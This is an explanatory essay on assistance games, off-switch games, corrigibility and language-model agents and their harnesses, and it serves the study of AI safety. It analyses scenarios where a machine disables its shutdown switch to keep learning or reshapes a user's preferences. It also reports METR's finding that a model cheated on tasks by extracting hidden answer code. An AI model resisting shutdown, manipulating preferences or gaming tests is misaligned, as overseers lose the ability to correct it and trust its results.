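A machine could learn a person's preferences first and act on them afterwards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares this approach with assistance, in which the machine learns while it helps. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites their work to explain that such an assistant can concentrate on the uncertainties that matter for its decisions. A building robot, for example, can dig a foundation before it knows what kind of roof the owner wants.

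Early systems of this kind were small. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated agents moved around a grid collecting objects, and only one knew which kind earned points. In one experiment, the other agent, the assistant, learned to infer the right kind and eventually earned nearly all the points. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) is about people who are still discovering what they like. An assistant that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

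*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. They build in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each mistake loses one. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

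The researchers first fixed a simulated person's behaviour, because Shah and colleagues had shown that finding the best assistant for a person whose behaviour is fixed amounts to solving a POMDP. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed almost completely. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to place hardly any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

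AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these estimates in a Monte Carlo tree search to compare possible moves.

The simulated person also has to behave like a real one. A simulation that planned for maximum reward finished 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A simulation that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions, finished 44%.

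They used this more realistic simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted the person's next move, much as autocomplete does for a programmer. The other received further training to copy a human assistant. The upper part of the table gives the earlier comparison with PPO, which used a different simulated person:

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
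|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Copy of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

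Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert who could not see the plan. The order varied between participants. Participants rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

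These results are good evidence that an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals can produce a useful assistant. However, the participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a transparent blueprint in front of them, and the researchers had a collection of similar houses to train the assistant on. Most human preferences come with neither a blueprint nor a collection of similar examples.

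The study also left out *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train chat assistants by rewarding answers that people rate highly, because it is hard to rate a single move in Minecraft. The researchers argue that this method can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, whereas an assistance game scores it on the person's actual goal. Since the experiment didn't compare the two methods, it doesn't establish which is better.

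### Deciding when to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to conversations. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several possible meanings of a user's request and weight each one. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience to the user, as the taxi did with its passenger.

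In one test, an assistant planned household cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

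In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, because answering first and waiting for a correction was often just as good. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason. They seem to have used the time to improve their answers instead of checking whether they had understood the request.

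REVOIR looks only one question ahead, a simplification similar to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. Language models also simulated the users in its tests. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the system with real users.

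## Does uncertainty solve the problem?

Russell's proposal predicts that a machine that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off. Critics have since questioned almost every assumption behind this prediction. Russell co-authored several of the critical papers.

### Deference fades as the machine learns

In the off-switch game, the machine gains less by waiting for the person's decision as it becomes more confident about whether its action is good. If a good action is worth 10 points and a bad one −20, and acting looks better than switching off, the gain from waiting is 20 times the probability that the action is bad. When that probability is 1%, the gain is 0.2 points, so the machine does better to act at once if asking loses more than that, for example through a short delay.

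This is harmless if the machine has learned the right thing. A taxi need not ask a regular passenger every morning how she likes to be driven. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *updated deference* that the machine may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. Suppose it is torn between two theories of what people want when they reach for its switch. By its own estimate, it has three options:

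| Option | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Guess which theory is right and act on it | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 70 |
| Resist, study people until it knows, then act | 95 |

Shutting down is better for the machine than guessing, but learning more is better than either. If the machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may therefore prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their own result.

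A designer who tried to prevent this by making the machine believe it can learn nothing from watching people would also remove its reason to defer, because it would learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch. Yudkowsky adds that a machine whose uncertainty no evidence can resolve will act on the average of the possibilities, as if its objective were fixed.

Russell answered him in an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that continuing to observe is also an action, and people might object to it, for example if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain that people would allow it to keep observing, it should propose doing so and let them decide. He also said that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. If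 they had ruled out the true objective but allowed one that differed from it by 0.1%, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that the machine will still be far from human values at that point under any learning rule people can currently write down. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct.

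Whether Russell's 99.9% figure holds depends on the kind of error. For the person who values two goods, with $x+y=10$ and true utility $\ln x+\ln y$, a machine that gives $y$ 10% too little weight will choose about $x=5.26$ and $y=4.74$, which lowers her utility by only 0.003 points. A machine that leaves $y$ out will push it towards zero, and her loss will grow without limit. Russell is therefore right about small errors of weighting, but Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the machine's list of possible objectives omits something essential.

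### When the machine's model is wrong

A programming error can also make a machine uncorrectable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an example in which one sign is wrong. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In one robot out of ten, the error turns the possible loss into a gain, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person does.

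This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, which takes 2.5 points off the average. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the person can expect to lose overall. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The person gets 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The rule fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown switch works.

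Another remedy is to give the robot as many points for shutting down as it expected to earn by continuing. This makes the robot indifferent to the switch once it can reach it. But the robot will still avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so, perhaps by using the switch's parts for something else. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on a machine whose whole model of human preferences has to be free of errors.

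*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a partial answer by looking for ways to make a mistaken robot err on the side of obedience. In its simulations, a robot infers from a person's orders how much she cares about various features of its actions. If the robot's model lacks some of the features she cares about, the robot obeys too rarely and can do worse than one that follows every order. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than necessary but still does better than the blindly obedient one. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

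Milli and colleagues also give the robot a trial period in which it obeys its first ten orders and checks its model against them. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether someone with those preferences would have given it. This check should nearly always pass. If it often fails, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. When the model lacked features, this robot did better than one without a trial period, and with a complete model it did just as well.

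"Should Robots Be Obedient?" argues that robots should not obey forever. People sometimes give orders that work against their own preferences, and a robot with a good model of those preferences can help them more by occasionally disobeying. Carey objects that testing the model for some kinds of error leaves the robot uncorrectable when it has others. This objection seems right, and it is a good reason to include a hard-coded off switch as well.

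#### Signals that overcome a bad starting guess

A prior can also include the right answer but give it too little weight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves that a robot can recover from this in certain games if it treats the person's actions as deliberate signals.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one more, the person first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially assigns this a probability of only 20%.

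If she puts her block at the side, an ordinary robot raises its estimate that she wants A to 33%, because someone who wanted B would have made the same move only half the time. It still thinks B is more likely, so it completes B by putting the last block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side, so she cannot get A with either move.

A robot that expects her to signal which shape she wants reasons differently. If she had wanted B, she would have put her block on top, because that would have left no doubt. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants A, and it finishes the right shape. This works for any initial probability of A above zero, provided that she is fully rational and signalling takes her no extra effort. The robot still needs to have the right shape on its list, so the method would not have helped with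 Carey's wrong sign.

### Private information and misheard answers

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers cases in which the machine knows something the person doesn't.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code suits either an old or a new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the person knows which version she is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

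| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Under the best policy, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

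The assistant could tell her which code it has. She could then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. But partial remedies, such as letting the assistant send one more message or giving the person better information, make it defer less in some games.

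Garber and colleagues argue that a designer may want such an assistant to defer even when deferring earns fewer points, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything the person cares about. This is their reply to the objection that the assistant is doing nothing wrong, since its policy is the one that benefits her most. They don't know how often their examples occur in practice.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that deference also depends on how well the machine receives the person's answer. Neth uses an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking a hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking has an expected value of 10 and asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5.

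Suppose that Rob sometimes mistakes yes for no and no for yes. In the first case, asking is still better unless he mishears Alice more than about 31% of the time. In the second, booking without asking becomes better at an error rate of just over 1%. Rob then estimates that little is at stake, but his estimate may be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

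Neth also objects that a rational machine may choose not to learn. The argument for waiting resembles a theorem by I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent's decision. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid evidence, because it might mislead them. Agents with only rough probabilities can also prefer to avoid it.

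Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many people are cautious in these ways and may want machines that share their caution. Updating beliefs exactly is also too hard for any practical computer in the worst case, so no realistic machine can be certain of doing it correctly. This disproves the guarantee, but it does not imply that machines will often refuse to learn, because a small chance of faulty updating is a reason to refuse only in some situations.

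### Reading preferences from behaviour

All the results so far assume that the machine knows roughly how people's choices relate to their preferences. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann questioned this assumption in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents". Suppose a passenger always takes the slow road to work. She may enjoy the scenery and be choosing well, or she may want to save time and be choosing badly. She may also have no preference and be following a habit. All three explanations fit every trip she makes.

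When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. For any account on which she pursues a goal well, there is another of almost the same complexity on which she has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. Some absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible, such as the one on which she wants to do exactly what she does. The machine therefore needs assumptions about human error that it cannot get from behaviour alone.

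Russell accepts that it needs such assumptions. In *Human Compatible* he discusses Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. Lee made moves that guaranteed his defeat because he could not calculate far enough ahead, not because he wanted to lose. To infer his preferences correctly from those moves, a machine needs a theory of how limited minds make decisions. Resource-rational analysis is one attempt to provide it.

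Critics answer that designers would have to write down rules for inferring human preferences instead of the preferences themselves, and would have to get those rules right the first time. Astral Codex Ten observes that people are sometimes wrong about what they want, and sometimes want a thing under one description but not under another.

Russell compared writing a rule for learning human preferences to writing a program that computes the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think anyone has one. Russell's analogy also makes the task look easier than it is, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, while nobody has a comparable check for a machine's account of what a person wants.

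### Preferences that change

Preferences also change over time, and a machine can influence them. Suppose an assistant plans a woman's evenings. She currently rates a concert at 8 and an evening of online videos at 3. If the assistant shows her only videos for several months, she will rate them at 9. An assistant designed to satisfy her later preferences as fully as possible should therefore change her tastes. By her present preferences, it would be replacing concerts she rates at 8 with videos she rates at 3.

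"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), by Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues, examines eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, such as using her present ones or her later ones. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. For example, a ban on all influence would stop a machine from teaching anyone anything. Making the machine uncertain about her current preferences doesn't help either. As Neth notes, an assistant might let people switch it off and still have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

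Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* that machines could learn people's preferences about *how* their preferences change. The woman might welcome a friend's recommendation but object to months of manipulation. This approach is promising where people have such preferences, but given enough time, a machine could influence those too.

### Whose preferences, and why preferences?

A machine designed to satisfy human preferences still has a fixed objective, even if it doesn't know what those preferences are, and that objective may be the wrong one. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) that preferences are a poor substitute for values. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking, and some values may not be comparable on a common scale.

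"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role and agreed on by the people the systems affect. A doctor, for instance, follows professional standards that patients and others have reason to accept, even when a patient would prefer something else. An AI assistant could have its own standards, which might require it to refuse some requests even when fulfilling them would satisfy its user.

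Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, including fairness and the welfare of others. People's reasons for wanting doctors to follow professional standards are then already part of their preferences. This answers the charge that he leaves values out, but it makes the machine's task harder, because the machine would have to infer from behaviour what a society could settle by discussion. Norms are easier to state and check, but people would first have to agree on them, and rules written in advance can fail in situations nobody foresaw.

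Another question is whose preferences should count, and Russell answers that everyone's should. A machine that serves only its owner has no reason to avoid harming other people. Russell imagines a loyal assistant that delays an official's flight so that its owner can get to an anniversary dinner. But an assistant that weighs everyone's preferences equally might leave its tired owner to help people in greater need abroad, and few customers would buy it.

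To combine people's preferences, Russell starts from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the machine satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the machine never ranks an option lower when everyone prefers it, the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights seem fair, but we cannot tell from people's choices whether one passenger's 10 points equal another's. Russell also argues, on moral grounds, that the designer should make the machine give no weight to a wish to see others suffer.

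### Three other designs

Some researchers would rather limit what a machine does with its objective, or build one that doesn't pursue objectives in the world at all.

| Design | How it limits harm | What designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | It picks at random from the better of many ordinary plans | A source of mostly safe plans |
| Agent with incomplete preferences | It has no preference about when it shuts down | Training that produces this gap in its preferences |
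| Scientist AI | It answers questions and has no goals in the world | A way to train accurate, disinterested prediction |

#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor described the *quantilizer* in 2016. It starts from plans that are ordinary for the task, such as those people would come up with. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 1% and there are 10,000 plans, it picks one of the best 100, each with equal probability.

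The choice is at most $1/q$ times as likely to be any particular plan as a random draw from the original range. So for any harm whatever, including one that the designer never thought of,

$$E[\text{harm from the quantilizer}]\le\frac{1}{q}\,E[\text{harm from an ordinary plan}]$$

If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% picks a catastrophic plan at most one time in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because the catastrophic plan may be the one that scores best on a faulty measure. Taylor also proves that no other rule achieves higher expected utility with the same guarantee.

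A quantilizer needs safe plans to choose from, but not a correct model of human preferences. It also cannot do much better than the best ordinary plans. The bound on harm loosens quickly if the machine makes many separate choices. With $q$ = 50% at each of ten steps, it grows by a factor of up to 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, so the designer should apply the method to whole plans where possible.

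#### Agents with incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley wants the off switch to keep working even if the machine has the wrong objective. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. He proposes dropping one of these conditions, completeness, which requires that an agent can compare any two options.

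The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it were going to shut down after four steps, it would prefer collecting three coins to two. But it would have no preference between any outcome in which it shuts down after four steps and any in which it shuts down after eight.

Incomplete preferences differ from the indifference that failed in Carey's example. An indifferent robot will avoid the switch to gain one extra point. When a robot's preferences are incomplete, an extra coin doesn't settle its choice, just as an extra $50 doesn't settle the choice between Rome and Oslo.

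In 2024, he and his colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds. Each agent could collect coins and press a button to delay its shutdown, and it played the same level several times in a row. Its reward depended on how many of the available coins it collected, but it earned less whenever it repeated a running time it had already chosen. The agents learned to vary how long they ran and to collect coins effectively whichever running time they chose.

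It is still uncertain whether far more capable agents would learn the same pattern and keep it in new situations. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may also do too little to avoid breaking down. And the method doesn't improve the agent's objective, so someone must notice a problem and press the switch in time.

This approach is compatible with Russell's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game and the shutdown problem together and, as its title indicates, argues for combining the two ideas with a third, non-Archimedean utilities. These allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions forbid. An agent with such utilities could treat obeying a shutdown command as more important than any number of coins.

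#### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system they call *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could account for the data. The other answers questions by weighting their predictions by how probable each theory is. As in an assistance game, the system allows for several possibilities instead of settling on one. But its uncertainty is about how the world works, and it does not act on anyone's behalf.

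The Scientist AI could be used to check the actions of other AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high. People would still have to define serious harm and set the limit, but they would not need a complete account of human preferences.

Even this system is an agent by Russell and Norvig's broad definition, since it receives questions and displays answers. If it worked as intended, it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would give the same answer whatever effect the answer had. Its designers have to ensure that its answers don't depend on their effects, since a system rewarded for correct predictions might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them.

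Users could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore want limits on how people use the system as well as how they build it. Such limits may be hard to maintain, because a company that wants work done without supervision has a commercial reason to automate this cycle of asking and acting.

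## Agents built on language models

A *language model* is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A *language-model agent* runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a command, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next turn. Russell and Norvig's framework predates these systems, but most of it applies to them easily, and the main difficulty is deciding what such an agent is trying to achieve.

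### A coding agent at work

Suppose the owner of an online shop notices that customers with a discount code pay for shipping twice. She asks a coding agent to fix this and gives it a copy of the shop's code. A PEAS description of the task might look like this:

| Performance measure | Environment | Actuators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charges, nothing else broken, readable code, low cost, no changes outside the task | Code, tests, terminal, network, the owner | Commands, file edits, messages | Command output, file contents, error messages, the owner's replies |

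The software around the model combines general instructions, a list of available commands and the owner's request into one text. The model continues this text with a few sentences of reasoning and a command to search the code for "shipping". The software runs the search and appends the results. Over the next few turns, the model opens a file, changes two lines and runs the shop's tests. One test fails, so the model corrects its change and runs the tests again. When they all pass, it writes the owner a summary and stops.

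A coding agent's task is partially observable, because the agent sees only the files it opens, and sequential, because a bad edit affects everything that follows. Network failures and unreliable tests make it stochastic. It is multiagent if other programmers work on the same code, and dynamic if they can change a file while the model is still writing. It is discrete, since the agent reads and writes only text. The agent knows the rules of the programming language but has to discover the rules of the team it works with.

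*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the training environment for such agents as a POMDP and classifies environments by eight attributes. Observability, stochasticity and continuity have close counterparts in the textbook. The paper adds feedback because a training environment must also produce a reward.

### From history to action

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, give a formal account of these agents that builds on Russell and Subramanian's. They developed it for agents that operate mobile phones, but it fits the coding agent equally well. A *history* contains everything the agent has observed and done so far:

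$$h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The agent function $\lambda$ maps each history of percepts and actions to a probability for every possible next action. Russell and Subramanian's version takes only percepts and returns a single action. Their agent's past actions follow from its percepts, so the function doesn't need them as input. A language-model agent usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, so the same percepts can lead to different actions, and the history has to record which ones were taken.

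Beechey and colleagues divide the agent into three parts. A context function $\psi$ turns the history into a text short enough for the model. The model, with weights $\theta$, produces an output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid\psi(h))$. A parser $\xi$ then extracts the action from the output, leaving out the reasoning. Together they give the agent function:

$$\lambda(a\mid h)=\sum_{y:\,\xi(y)=a}\pi_\theta(y\mid\psi(h))$$

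The probability that the agent takes an action is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that contain that action. If outputs that end by running the tests have a total probability of 60%, the agent runs the tests 60% of the time, even if the reasoning before that action differs between outputs.

The context function matters because every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Suppose the limit is 175,000 characters and each run of the shop's tests prints 10,000. After 17 runs the window is almost full. If the software then deletes the oldest text, it may delete the owner's instruction not to touch the payment system. The instruction would still be in the history but missing from $\psi(h)$, so the agent would behave as if she had never given it. A better model would not help, because it would receive the same shortened text. The textbook judges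 an action against the whole percept sequence, so the fault lies in the part of the program that shortened the sequence.

Larger context windows delay the point at which an agent's history no longer fits, but DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, doubts that they will ever hold all of it. This is because agents may eventually run for decades, it would be very inefficient to reprocess the entire record before each action, and current models perform worse on very long inputs.

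### What belongs to the agent program

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's input, processes its output, calls tools and keeps track of state. In the textbook's terms, the agent program comprises the weights, the rule for sampling tokens and the harness, and the computers that run them are the architecture.

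An earlier scheme divided the program more finely. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, borrowed from Soar, a program architecture of the 1980s that chose its actions by matching stored rules against a working memory. Their scheme, CoALA, gives an agent four kinds of memory:

| Memory | What it holds | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision | The request and the latest test results |
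| Episodic | Past experience | A log of last week's repairs |
| Semantic | Facts | Notes on how the shop's code is organized |
| Procedural | How to do things | The model's weights and the harness code |

CoALA also separates external actions, such as running a command, from internal ones, in which the agent reasons, reads from long-term memory or writes to it. The harness's main loop arranges these actions into a cycle in which the agent proposes actions, may evaluate them, and then carries one out.

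Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it add facts or experiences, because the changes could introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions. An agent that can edit its own harness also doesn't fit Russell and Subramanian's definitions, which assume that an agent's actions never change its program.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says that CoALA has become the standard reference for agent memory, but finds that it distinguishes facts from experiences without giving separate rules for retaining them. For example, a shop's coding agent should remember which database the shop uses until somebody changes it. The agent can let a correction the owner made yesterday fade, unless similar corrections show a lasting preference.

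### One model, two harnesses

A benchmark result from September 2026 shows how much the harness can contribute to an agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

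| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as striking when the setting is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

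OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the model could no longer see the oldest moves either. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the finding.

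In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the standard harness erases most of the agent program's internal state between moves. The two harnesses therefore produce two agent functions from the same weights, and it is impossible to say how good Astra is at these games without specifying the rest of the program.

ARC Prize keeps both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter tests a model with the support its developer designed for it. The adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use that support. Much of the press mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the non-public games, although only Sol's figure comes from the standard harness.

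### One set of runs, three time horizons

The score also depends on the performance measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

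The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A few long tasks can make this much difference. Suppose the model attempts ten 12-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the runs with cheating are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. Twelve hours is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first scoring method but within it under the other two.

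METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three numbers robust. Discarding the runs with cheating left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

Russell and Norvig advise scoring an agent by what one wants achieved in the environment. This favours the first row for a customer like the shop owner, who gains nothing from a repair that only fools the tests. But someone assessing danger wants to know what the model could do, and the first row may understate this, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

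### Which of the five designs?

The coding agent keeps a record of what it has seen, and its owner can give it a new goal in a sentence, so it is more flexible than a simple reflex agent. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it is a model-based, goal-based agent. The notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order, in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. In a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to simulate the games and checked their predictions against what happened.

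An agent built on a language model is also a learning agent, though most of its learning happens before anyone uses it. The developer's training process adjusts the model's weights, with automatic tests or human ratings as the critic. During use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the agent learns only through what it adds to its context and files.

Such agents also appear to pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which the three-line vacuum program failed. A competent coding agent would stop using its usual test command if it read in the shop's manual that the command now charged real customers.

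The utility-based design fits language-model agents less well. Sumers and colleagues sorted five early agents by how they made decisions, and three of them proposed an action and carried it out. Those three programs had no step that assigned values to alternatives and compared them, though a model might still make such comparisons inside its weights, or behave as if it did.

### Do they have a utility function?

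The most direct evidence that language models might have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these states, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the models chose each one.

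They fitted these choices to a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ depends on $d$, the gap between their means, and on $s^2$, the sum of their variances:

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi(d/s)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has a mean one point higher than $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

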